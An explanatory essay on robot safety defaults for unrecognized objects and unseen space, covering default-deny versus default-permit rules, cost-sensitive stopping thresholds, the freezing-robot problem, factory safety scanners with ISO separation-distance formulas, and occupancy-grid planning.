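# Treating the unrecognized as a person: default-deny rules in robots and the freezing-robot problem

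## What a robot can do with something it does not recognize

Robots that move among people use software to sort what their sensors detect into known classes, such as wall, chair, dog, and person. When the software can't classify something, the robot needs a default behavior until it gets better information. A cautious default prevents some injuries but also makes the robot stop when it doesn't need to, so engineers have to decide how many unnecessary stops to accept for each injury prevented.

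A home robot carrying laundry down a hallway in the evening might detect a dark heap, about knee-high, two metres ahead. The heap may be a coat that slid off its hook or a child crouching with their back to the robot, and the software cannot classify it. The gap between the heap and the wall is just wide enough for the robot to pass.

### What exactly is unknown

The heap is an *unrecognized object*, which means the sensors detect it but the robot cannot assign it to a known class. The floor behind it is *unobserved space*, which the sensors have not yet scanned and which may be empty or occupied.

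A robot can identify everything in view and still face an *unverified fact*, a condition that a safety rule depends on and that the robot has not confirmed. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, stops halfway through rinsing it, and is later asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. The robot can recognize the cloth without knowing whether it is clean. A log entry reading "cleaned" does not confirm that it is, because a robot can start a rinse without finishing it.

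Each kind of uncertainty needs a different remedy. The robot has to move a sensor to see unobserved space. A closer look or a better classifier may identify the heap. Neither helps with a glass that may be hot, because hot and cold glasses look almost identical to a camera. The robot needs a thermal sensor for that, or has to ask whoever poured the drink.

### Obstacle or person

The robot in the hallway can ignore the heap and drive on, which would be reckless here but is the right response to a patch of sunlight or a wisp of steam. It can also treat the heap as a fixed obstacle and steer around it, or treat it as a person.

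Steering around something may not protect it enough, because a robot treats an obstacle as taking up only its own volume and sets the clearance mostly by how far the robot travels before it stops. *AnyUser* (2026), which describes a system for directing domestic robots with sketches, calculates this clearance as v²/(2a) + vt + δ, where v²/(2a) is the braking distance at speed v and deceleration a, vt is the distance covered during a reaction delay t, and δ is an allowance for sensor error. At 0.30 metres per second, with a deceleration of 0.60 metres per second squared, a delay of a tenth of a second and 10 centimetres for sensor error, the clearance is about 21 centimetres. The paper rounds this up to 25 and then uses 30 for extra margin.

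A child may stand up, turn round or run into the robot's path, and a bump that leaves a coat unharmed can injure a child. So people trigger extra rules. The tests in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that control a humanoid robot, require the robot to keep to 30 percent of its top speed when a human is less than 1 metre away, and not to move at all within half a metre. These numbers come from a different machine, but put them side by side in the hallway. Suppose the robot can get past the heap with 40 centimetres to spare. Under the obstacle distance it drives on. Under the person rule it may not move. (Read literally, the person rule also forbids backing away from a child who has crawled up to the robot.)

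Keeping people comfortable requires the robot to react from much further away. *Look Further* (2026) reports a pilot study in which a robot approached people in a straight corridor and moved to the side at various distances. Swerving at 2 or 4 metres made participants feel less safe, 6 metres still felt uncomfortably close, and 10 metres confused some of them. The researchers chose 8 metres. A robot that first notices the heap at 2 metres is too late to move aside at a comfortable distance.

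Some designs class people as obstacles. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes a robot that tracks one chosen person. If that person's estimated position falls inside a safety circle around the robot, the robot deletes its navigation goal and stops. It treats everyone else as an obstacle, going around them if it can and otherwise stopping to look for another path. This is tolerable for adults who see the robot coming and step aside, but riskier for a child facing the other way.

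### Assuming that the unlisted does not exist

Much software treats a fact as false if it cannot prove it from its records, a rule that Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the *closed-world assumption*. The standard example is an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program should conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities. Listing every connection that does not exist would be impractical because there are far more of those than real ones.

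The shortcut is sound only when there are, in Reiter's words, "no gaps in our knowledge". An airline can meet that condition because it schedules the flights and compiles the list. Nobody compiles a complete list of what is on a hallway floor, so a robot that drives wherever its map shows no people is not justified in inferring that nobody is there.

Reiter's two-line example illustrates a further difficulty with the heap. Suppose a database records that one of two statements is true, but not which. Neither statement can be proved from the database, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record that one is true. In the hallway, a program that knows only that the heap is a coat or a child would conclude that it is neither, and so contradict itself. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, the program can return "a coat or a child" without deciding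 which.

That is accurate, but it does not settle whether the robot should move. A *default-deny* rule forbids or restricts action near anything not positively identified as safe. A *default-permit* rule allows action unless a known hazard has been identified. Both rules depend on a list and draw a conclusion from what is missing. If a hazard is missing from a default-permit list, the robot may drive into it, whereas a safe object missing from a default-deny list makes the robot stop.

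The principle comes from computer security. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which set out eight principles for designing secure systems. They credited one of these, "fail-safe defaults", to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argued that a bug in a system that grants permissions tends to keep out somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a bug in a system that lists exclusions tends to let somebody in, and nobody may notice. The same asymmetry holds for robots. A *false alarm*, a protective reaction to something harmless, is easy to spot because people can see the robot stopped in front of, say, a coat. A tendency towards the *missed person*, the failure to protect someone because the robot took them for something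 else or for nothing, may go unnoticed until someone needs that protection.

The weak point in the analogy, though, is the word "safe". Massacci argues that the 1975 principle rests on an unstated assumption that the system's purpose is to use information. Refusing a user extra data leaves them where they were before asking, but refusal can leave people worse off when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, a flood of hostile internet traffic stopped a heating system from reaching its server. The system repeatedly rebooted and failed to connect, then shut the heating down. Residents got it back after a freezing week, when someone disconnected the system by hand. Massacci also cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where anti-stall software fed by faulty sensors kept overriding the pilots.

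A robot that stops in a doorway can cause harm by stopping, as a heating system can by shutting off, because it is a heavy object where people need to walk, perhaps in a hurry. Refusing a login is less risky, and a locked-out user can come back with the right password, whereas there is no equivalent way for a coat to clear itself with a robot that doesn't recognize it.

### How likely is likely enough

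For a single decision there is an exact answer to when the robot should treat the heap as a person. Let p be the probability that it is one. Let H be the expected harm of not protecting a person, and D the cost of a needless stop. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the robot protects, it pays D whenever the heap turns out to be a coat, so the expected cost is (1 − p)D. If it does not protect, the expected cost is pH. Protecting is the cheaper choice when pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

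p > D/(D + H).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this threshold for software that sorts cases into two classes. Ling and Sheng (2008) derive it the same way in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. The threshold means that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

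If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If H is 99 times D, the threshold is one in 100. If H is 99,999 times D, it is one in 100,000, and the robot should stop for heaps that are almost certainly laundry. If it stops for 100,000 heaps that are each exactly at that threshold, one is a person and the other 99,999 stops are needless. Together, those needless stops are as bad as the one harm avoided.

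There are no standard values for H and D, and medicine has had the same problem. Almost fifty years ago, Pauker and Kassirer worked out an equivalent threshold for treating a patient, but Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, argue that doctors seldom use it because it requires a number for every harm and benefit. They instead start from p and compute (1 − p)/p, which is how many times worse under-reacting must be than over-reacting to justify acting. A patient with a 6 percent chance of developing a symptomatic infection gives a ratio of about 16. A heap with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a child gives 999, so stopping is justified if driving into a child would be at least 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly. For a heavy robot at walking pace, most parents would quickly say it is. The answer is less obvious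 for a light, padded robot moving at a crawl, because H depends on what the robot is about to do as well as on what the heap is.

The estimate of p is the less reliable input. Ling and Sheng stress that the method needs accurate probabilities, and that some classifiers cannot supply them because they were built to pick the right class. Elkan notes that one common type, the naive Bayes classifier, tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1. This does little harm when the threshold is one half, but if the threshold is one in 100,000 and the classifier returns one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand, the robot will keep going.

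### What the formula leaves out

The formula considers only one stop. Suppose the robot halts, waits ten seconds and scans the heap again from the same spot. The heap has not moved, so p is about the same, and the inequality will keep giving the same result all night. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot in this sort of loop, where "do nothing" scores slightly better than any step forward in every round of planning. The harm from unnecessary stops also adds up across encounters, since an owner who has had to help the robot past ten coats may switch the safeguard off, leaving people unprotected.

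The formula also doesn't account for the danger of stopping unless someone includes it in D. Tsai and colleagues point out that hard braking can spill a hot drink and that a robot that suddenly freezes its joints may lose its balance. They cite an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. When the controller did not allow for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller did, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The safer stop takes longer, so the robot has to begin it earlier. If the robot in the hallway carried soup instead of laundry, and a spill could do as much harm as a collision, D would equal H and the threshold would rise to one half.

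The robot can do more than proceed or wait, which is probably the most important point missing from a comparison of those two choices. It could edge sideways to see the far side of the heap, or ask "Is someone there?" and wait for an answer. When safety depends on an unresolved fact, Tsai and colleagues recommend treating the fact as unknown rather than safe, then looking from another viewpoint or asking the user. A safe look that settles the question is worth taking whenever the loss from looking is smaller than both pH, the expected loss from proceeding, and (1 − p)D, the expected loss from waiting. If H is anywhere near 99,999 times D, a few seconds of looking will usually be better than waiting indefinitely.

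### When a stop counts as freezing

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the freezing-robot problem. When a robot's surroundings become too complex, its planning software rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a workable path typically exists. The definition includes these manoeuvres because a robot can move without making progress. They can also be worse than standing still, as Trautman warns that highly evasive paths can be dangerous.

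*Freezing* means stopping, or making no useful progress, because the robot classifies every available action as unsafe although a safe one exists. "Safe" here means safe on the evidence available at the time, not in hindsight. If the heap fills the hallway, there is no other route and nobody answers, waiting is justified even if the heap turns out to be a coat. That was a false alarm, but the robot did not freeze. If the heap really is a child, and the robot stands in front of it for twenty minutes when it could have backed off and gone through the kitchen, the robot has frozen even though there was no false alarm.

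Tsai and colleagues similarly distinguish "safe noncompletion", where the task fails but the protection holds, from unnecessary refusal. The two can look identical from the outside, and other faults can look like either. *The Irrational Machine* lists causes for a robot that plans endlessly without taking a step. One is freezing in the strict sense, where safety margins are so wide that they rule out every first move. Another is a planner that keeps switching between two equally good routes, which narrower safety margins would not fix.

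## Factory safety scanners that treat every object as a person

The heap in the hallway caused trouble because the robot tried to classify it and failed. Many factory machines have safety sensors that don't classify objects at all. A *safety laser scanner* sweeps an infrared beam across a plane, often a little above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If the scanner detects something large enough inside a zone that an engineer has set around the machine, the machine slows down or stops. A *light curtain* sends a row of beams across an opening, and the machine stops when something blocks a beam.

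Factory safety scanners are among the simplest default-deny systems in use. They stop the machine for a worker, a broom or a passing trolley. *Safety Laser Scanners*, by the Japanese sensor maker Keyence, describes driverless factory vehicles that stop for any "person or object" ahead and cannot start while one is near.

Only the object's size matters. *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place such sensors, defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* gives minimum object sizes from 30 to 150 millimetres. The range is shorter when the scanner must detect smaller objects: its outer zone can extend 10 metres for objects 70 millimetres across, but only 4.5 metres for objects of 30. "Every object" therefore means every object above a set size that crosses the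 scanned plane. People can lean over that plane, so ISO 13855 requires engineers to check whether someone could get to the machine by reaching over, through, around or under the detection zone.

### Warning fields, protective fields and restarts

Engineers usually set up two zones, an outer *warning field* and an inner *protective field*. SICK, a German sensor maker, describes a vehicle driving towards a person in one of its manuals. Once the person is inside the warning field, a light or horn goes off. If the person doesn't react and the vehicle keeps coming, the scanner detects them in the protective field and switches off its safety outputs, which stops the vehicle before it reaches them. Keyence labels the warning zone "non safety related" in its specifications, which means the machine has to be safe without it.

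A robot arm can slow down gradually between the two boundaries. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied cells, the work areas around individual robots, where the arm does this. Its speed is full speed multiplied by (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀), where d is the distance between the operator and the robot, and d₀ and d₁ are the distances from the robot to the edges of the protective and warning fields. Halfway between the two edges, the arm runs at half speed. More elaborate curves would also work, but a safety assessor can easily follow a straight line.

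A default-deny rule needs a list of what is safe, and a safety scanner's list is a floor plan that marks its protective field. An engineer checks permanent objects, such as walls and workbenches, once and leaves them outside the field, because the machine would never run with them inside. The scanner treats anything that later appears inside the field as a person.

Restarting is harder than stopping because the field can be empty while a worker who has walked through a light curtain is still standing between the curtain and the machine. Where a whole person can fit inside the guarded space, ISO 13855 requires extra measures against an unexpected restart. A common one is the *restart interlock*. ManualsHive's *Protective field*, a copy of scanner-manual text, describes it as a function that keeps the machine from starting by itself after the sensor has tripped. Someone has to press a reset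 button first, and engineers have to place that button where nobody inside the guarded space can reach it. The person who presses it is in effect answering a confirmation request, and can see whether a colleague is still inside.

Some systems restart automatically. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a setup at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which laser scanners tracked humans "or any moving objects" and a computer sent the robot stop and restart commands depending on their distance from it. Automatic restart is reasonable only if the sensors cover all the space where a person could be.

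### Why the safety function leaves classification out

A classifier would cause fewer false alarms, but it could also fail to recognize a person. It is also hard to certify. An inspector can check a scanner by putting a test piece into its field and seeing whether the machine stops, but no equivalent test piece exists for a person, who may be crouching, carrying a box or wearing a welding mask.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition generally required safety functions to reach performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades. The 2025 edition sets minimum grades for specific functions in a binding annex. Even a neural network that is right about people 99 percent of the time, which would be a good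 research result, would be a poor substitute for a light curtain.

Sensors can also miss a body part that is present, as Clara Vu, a co-founder of Veo Robotics, points out in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*. Dark fabric, for example, may not return enough infrared light. Veo's system therefore sorts space into empty, occupied and unknown, and counts a region as empty only if the sensors can detect something behind it. The robot must treat unknown space as occupied.

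Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, wanted to relax the rule for driverless vehicles, which often pass close to robot arms. Each passing vehicle slows the arm as if it were a worker. The researchers pointed a thermal camera at the area. If the warmest spot in view was hotter than 24 °C, the software would treat the object as a person, and otherwise as a machine.

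With a narrow-angle camera, this distance was 4 metres in a room at about 22 °C. Readings with a person present were always more than 5 degrees above those of the empty room. With a wide-angle camera, a person 2.5 metres away or more gave about the same reading as an empty room. According to the paper, a vehicle with a hot motor would be mistaken for a person, which wastes time but hurts no one. Missing a person is the dangerous error, and the wide-angle camera would make it routinely. The method turns a default-deny rule into a default-permit one, because the arm speeds up whenever the camera detects no warmth.

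The same paper suggests a softer version, in which the software multiplies the distance reserved for a person's approach by the probability that the object is a person. At a probability of one half, the arm keeps half of that distance, which is too much for a trolley and too little for a worker, who will cover all of it. The threshold from the hallway example handles this better because it uses the probability to choose either the distance for a person or the distance for a trolley, so the result is right for one of them.

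Bajrami and colleagues use a learned model without making anyone's safety depend on it. Their camera system tracks people's skeletons for several shifts and recommends a better protective field, which a safety engineer reviews before anyone changes the scanner. If the model makes a mistake, the recommendation gets worse, but the scanner still stops the arm. The companies involved would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise.

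### The separation distance

The protective field has to be deep enough for the machine to stop before a person gets to it. This depth is the *separation distance*. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, calculates it for robots as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves before its brakes engage, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is the intrusion allowance, which is how far a part of the body can reach into the field before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

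The 2016 document was only guidance. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the distance formulas moved into a binding annex in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of the standard for companies that install robots.

ISO 13855, which covers machinery in general, groups the same quantities differently. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 formula for a machine that stays in one place as S = K × T + D_DS + Z. The approach speed K is 1.6 metres per second for someone walking and 2 for a hand or arm. T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and an engineer who measures it must use the slowest of ten trials. D_DS is the new symbol for the intrusion allowance. Z covers measurement error, stray reflections and weakened brakes. The result must be at least 10 centimetres.

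If the machine itself moves, the 2024 edition adds a term S_M for the distance the hazard travels. For a machine that brakes steadily from speed v and was not speeding up when it detected the person, S_M is vt + v²/(2a), the same reaction and braking distances as in the hallway robot's clearance from obstacles.

| What the gap has to cover | ISO/TS 15066 | ISO 13855:2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's approach during reaction and stopping | S_h | K × T |
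| The machine's own travel | S_r + S_s | S_M |
| Intrusion before the sensor responds | C | D_DS |
| Measurement error | Z_d + Z_r | Z |

At walking speed, every tenth of a second of reaction or braking time adds 16 centimetres to the field, even if the machine is stationary. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, reports that a scanner's readings get very imprecise at the edges of objects, so users also have to add the margin that the manufacturer specifies. It also found that users sometimes set up fields with the wrong dimensions.

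### What the distance costs in space and time

Himmelsbach and colleagues calculated the separation distance for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second and a worker approaching at 1.6. It came to 2.92 metres, leaving out intrusion and measurement error. Judging from their numbers, the arm needs about half a second to react and another half to brake, so the worker's approach accounts for 1.6 metres of the total. If the approaching object were certain to be a vehicle that keeps to its lane, the arm would need only about 1.3 metres. Elsewhere the paper gives the reduction as 3.5 metres to 1.5, which is also a cut of more than half. These are calculations, and nobody measured how much production the shorter distance would save.

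A field that deep often extends into a walkway, and then the arm stops for people who aren't working with it. The formula allows a smaller field only if the arm moves more slowly or brakes harder, and heavy robots can't brake much harder without straining their drives or the workpiece. Bajrami and colleagues therefore looked for the field that loses the least time overall. They replayed the recorded movements of people around the cell against each permissible field, counted the stops each would have caused, and added the time lost to stops to the time lost to slower motion.

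This calculation includes neither the probability that a person is present nor the cost of an injury. The standard sets the required protection first, and the optimisation only chooses among fields that already provide it. The factory therefore doesn't have to weigh an injury to a worker's hand against a few seconds of lost output each time the scanner trips.

The researchers installed the system in two working cells at two companies. Operators spent most of their time in a small area in front of the workpiece and rarely entered much of the rest of the zone. In the cell the paper describes in detail, the safety distance could drop from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells. The sample is only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data out of the paper, so the 9 percent suggests that longer safety distances reduce productivity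 but is not a reliable estimate of how much.

Norcross and Marvel, who had worked on the 2012 testbed, examined how to put separation monitoring into practice in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (2017). Much of the research since then has tried to shrink the zones while the robot is running, and laboratory studies have found larger savings. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scalera and others, whose controller continuously resized the zones to fit the robot's motion. It cut total task time by up to 60.8 percent compared with a fixed implementation of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5 percent compared with another adjustable method. With the larger reduction, a job that took 100 minutes with fixed zones would take about 39. But the study used a single arm making rehearsed movements, and the controller received the person's position from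 a well-placed sensor. I expect savings on a real shop floor to be much closer to the 9 percent.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes some unnecessary halts to controllers that assume a person keeps walking at constant speed. The paper's alternative uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they will get to the robot while it stops. The stops are also irregular, and *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) names them as a major reason it is hard to predict how long a job will take.

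Even so, factories are reluctant to change. In a survey of German robot installers that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75 percent said that safety standards limit what their robots can achieve, but only 32 percent thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell that was already running. Any change to an approved safety design requires a new risk assessment. The team could not find a third company willing to try the system. A 9 percent gain apparently did not justify the new assessment, which suggests that most factories can tolerate the false alarms, although some workers respond to them by bypassing the guard.

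### The same rule in a home corridor

The formula also shows what would happen if the laundry robot treated the heap as a factory scanner would. This illustration assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared, and 0.2 metres in total for intrusion and measurement error. These numbers do not come from a real product.

While the robot reacts and brakes, a person can cover 1.6 × (0.1 + v/2) metres, or 0.16 + 0.8v. The robot itself covers 0.1v + v²/4. With the fixed allowance, the required gap in metres is

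- near a possible person: 0.36 + 0.9v + 0.25v²
- near a fixed obstacle: 0.2 + 0.1v + 0.25v²

The obstacle version is the same as the person version without the walking. A robot normally needs the formula the other way round, because the hallway fixes the gap and the robot has to choose a speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives a robot's maximum safe speed from the current distance to a person in this way. Solving the two formulas above for v gives:

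| Gap | Top speed past a fixed obstacle | Top speed past a possible person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.46 m/s | cannot pass |
| 0.4 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.91 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.60 m/s | 0.61 m/s |

With half a metre of clearance, the robot may pass a coat at about 0.9 metres per second, but it must slow to 0.15 for an object that might be a child. At that speed, each metre takes nearly seven seconds. With less than 0.36 metres of clearance, it cannot pass the possible child at any speed, because the child could close the gap before the robot began to brake.

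Most of the half metre allows for the person's movement. At 0.15 metres per second, the robot travels only about 2 centimetres before it stops, while a walking person covers 28. The remaining 20 centimetres are the fixed allowance. Better hardware would raise the permitted speed somewhat, to about 0.26 metres per second if the robot had twice the braking and its load could withstand it, or to about 0.25 if the fixed allowance were halved.

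Reaction time matters much more. If the robot took half a second to react, as Himmelsbach's example implies, a person could walk 0.8 metres before the brakes engaged. The robot would therefore have to stay at least a metre away from anything unidentified, and few hallways have that much room beside a pile of laundry.

The calculation makes the gap larger than necessary in two ways. It assumes that the robot and the person head straight for each other, whereas a robot driving past a heap moves mostly alongside it. It also assumes that a crouching child reaches full walking speed instantly. But the gap is too small if the child runs. At 3 metres per second, a child covers 0.3 metres during the reaction time alone, and the robot would have to stand still at a gap of half a metre. The formula also treats a stationary robot as harmless, although it could block someone's way to the bathroom.

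### What a factory has and a home lacks

The factory standards do not cover a household robot that carries laundry past children. ISO 13855 applies to safeguards that protect people aged 14 and over, and it excludes running, jumping and falling. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the exclusions from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 include consumer products for domestic use and service robots that interact with the public. The second part of ISO 10218 also excludes robots on mobile platforms.

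These exclusions match the conditions that make the policy work. A factory can keep the floor around a machine clear, so few unknown objects turn up and most things that trip the scanner are people. In a home, most would be objects such as bags, shoes, toys and laundry. These are on the floor every day and change position overnight, and nobody draws a new protective field each time. The vehicle rule of not starting up with an object nearby would leave a home robot parked beside a laundry basket until someone moved the basket. Letting the robot creep would not fully solve the problem, since robots in simulated kitchens have stalled under slow-speed rules.

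Factory staff are also trained adults who know where the line on the floor is and why the arm has stopped, unlike a toddler or a dinner guest. Finally, a factory has someone whose job includes picking up the broom that stopped the machine, checking that no one is behind it and pressing reset. A home robot that stops in a hallway at night may have to wait until morning for someone to do this, or wake them up.

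## Occupancy grids and space the robot has not seen

A factory engineer can draw a protective field once because the floor stays the same. A home robot has to work out which parts of the floor are free and keep updating the answer as people move things. Many robots do this with an *occupancy grid*, a map that divides space into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. At first most cells have no readings, so the software also needs a rule for floor the robot has never seen.

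### How a cell gets its probability

The method goes back to sonar-guided robots of the 1980s. In *Occupancy Grids*, Elfes (2013) gives each cell two possible states, occupied and empty. Each state has a probability of one half before the first reading, because there is no evidence either way.

Suppose a perfect range sensor on the laundry robot measures 2 metres to the heap. The cells along the beam drop to 0, the cell at 2 metres rises to 1, and the cells behind it stay at one half. Real sensors make mistakes, so each reading only shifts the probability. If p is the probability that a cell is occupied, its odds are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' theorem gives

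new odds = old odds × P(reading | occupied) / P(reading | empty).

Elfes writes the update in probabilities. Programmers usually take the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into an addition:

ℓ_new = ℓ_old + ln [P(reading | occupied) / P(reading | empty)].

An unseen cell starts at ℓ = 0. ℓ rises with evidence that the cell is occupied and falls with evidence that it is empty.

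For real values, Banfi, Woo and Campbell (2022), in *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps*, use a sensor model in which one hit (the beam reflects from inside the cell) takes an unseen cell to 0.7, and one miss (the beam passes through) takes it to 0.2. In log-odds, a hit adds 0.85 and a miss subtracts 1.39. Take a cell at the front edge of the heap, where the first two beams hit and the third passes just over a fold of cloth:

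| Reading | Change in ℓ | ℓ | Probability occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hit | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Hit | +0.85 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Miss | −1.39 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Elfes's basic rule labels a cell occupied if the probability that it is occupied is above one half, empty if below, and unknown if exactly one half. After three readings, the cell still counts as occupied. A second miss would lower the probability to 0.25, and the front edge of the heap would disappear from the map.

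The update treats every reading as independent evidence, which is a weakness when the robot stands still. If every beam from one spot passes just over a low object, three misses lower an unseen cell's occupancy probability from 0.5 to about 0.015, although the robot has in effect made the same mistake three times. The method also estimates each cell separately. Elfes accepts this because a map of m by m cells has 2^(m²) possible arrangements, or about 10³⁰ for a 10-by-10 map.

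Once readings arrive, a cell's probability of being occupied is rarely exactly one half, so Elfes suggests a wider band for "unknown". Banfi and colleagues count a cell as free at 0.18 or below and as an obstacle at 0.75 or above. They treat cells in between as uncertain and separate them from cells with no readings. The heap's cell, at 0.58, would be uncertain.

Elfes also mentions rules that consider how bad each error would be. For a single cell, the threshold from the hallway example, D/(D + H), is below one half whenever a collision is worse than a needless stop. An unseen cell at one half is then above the threshold, so the robot should stay out of it. But the one half reflects ignorance, not an estimate of how cluttered the floor is. Elfes notes that measurements of the area could supply a better starting value, which would be much lower in a mostly bare hallway.

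### An obstacle without a name

Like a factory scanner, an occupancy grid records that something is there but not what it is. The robot, however, treats whatever it finds as an obstacle rather than a person. A coat and a crouching child can both produce a cell with an occupancy probability of 0.84, and the robot steers around both.

However, the robot gives the child only the clearance it would give an obstacle, about 21 centimetres in the earlier example. Elfes notes that cells could also store other properties, such as danger or reachability, but the paper estimates only occupancy.

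Papers on grids use "unknown space" for unobserved space, so the heap, which the sensors do detect, is not "unknown" in their sense.

### Free until seen, or occupied until seen

In *An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight*, Oleynikova, Lanegger and colleagues (2018) call a planner *optimistic* if it treats all unobserved space as free, which is a default-permit rule, and *pessimistic* if it treats all of it as occupied, which is default-deny.

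The mainstream approach, according to Banfi and colleagues, is to optimistically treat unseen space as free. The robot plans the shortest path through it and replans if an obstacle turns up. This is easy to program and usually works, since most unseen floor in an uncluttered building is empty. Oleynikova and colleagues, whose drones were meant to inspect earthquake-damaged buildings, argue that the assumption gets worse as obstacles become denser and the sensor's field of view narrower.

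Optimistic planning, which treats unseen space as free, fails at blind corners when the robot sees an obstacle too late to stop or swerve. In *FASTER*, Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020) simulated a drone turning a corner with an obstacle hidden just behind it. Using optimistic plans alone, the drone got through in all five runs with a speed limit of 4 metres per second, in two of five at 6, and in none of five at 8.

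A pessimistic robot may be unable to start moving. When someone switches it on, it has never observed the space it is standing in, so it treats that space as an obstacle. Its camera may not help much, because a camera with a 90-degree field of view, mounted at the front of a robot half a metre wide, sees a strip as wide as the robot only from 25 centimetres ahead. The robot can't confirm that the floor in between is clear, so it isn't allowed to cross it to reach the floor it can see. Oleynikova and colleagues describe this as paralysing the robot.

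Doubtful readings can block a robot in the same way. In simulations by Banfi and colleagues, one planner used camera readings out to 7 metres and treated any cell with an occupancy probability above 0.3 as an obstacle. In a room with two entrances and a noisy camera, it declared the goal unreachable in 79 of 80 runs from one group of starting points. A version that ignored readings beyond 3.5 metres reached the goal in all 80. A safe path existed, so the first robot froze in the strict sense. Discarding distant readings helped partly because both planners treated unseen cells as free, so the 3.5-metre version could plan paths across floor that the 7-metre version had filled with false obstacles. With a less noisy camera, the 7-metre version also reached the goal in all 80 runs.

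### The speed limit that pessimism imposes

A pessimistic robot must always be able to stop before the edge of the space it has seen. At speed v and deceleration a, its braking distance v²/(2a) must not exceed d, the free distance it can see along its path, which gives

v ≤ √(2ad).

Four times the view allows only twice the speed. A reaction time t adds a distance vt, and the limit becomes √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With the braking and reaction time from the corridor example, 2 metres per second squared and a tenth of a second, the limits are:

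| Free distance seen | Limit with instant braking | Limit with 0.1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.82 m/s |
| 1 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.81 m/s |
| 4 m | 4.0 m/s | 3.80 m/s |

At 0.3 metres per second, a home robot needs to see only about 5 centimetres of free floor ahead. Treating unseen space as occupied therefore hardly slows it down, and the main drawback is that it cannot enter some places. A drone flying at 8 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs to see 5.3 metres of free space ahead, which it seldom can among trees or furniture. This is why most of the work on planners that relax this assumption has come from drone researchers.

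The formula assumes that whatever is out of sight stands still. If a person may walk out from behind the corner, the robot needs the longer separation distance.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) starts from the same point, that a robot may already be unable to avoid an obstacle that is still some distance away. Calculating exactly which positions and speeds let the robot avoid a collision takes too long to repeat for every new view, so Derajić trains neural networks to approximate the result. In several of the methods, the network only supplies a non-negative correction, which the software subtracts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A badly trained network may still underestimate how much room the robot needs to stop, but it cannot make a mapped obstacle count as free space.

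### A small space that the robot assumes is clear

Oleynikova and colleagues make one exception to their pessimistic rule so that the drone can start moving. The software places two spheres around the drone's current position. It treats unobserved space as free inside the smaller sphere, which is only slightly larger than the drone, and as occupied in the rest of the larger sphere, which covers roughly the area in which the drone plans its next moves. The software marks these values as made up and overwrites them when real measurements arrive.

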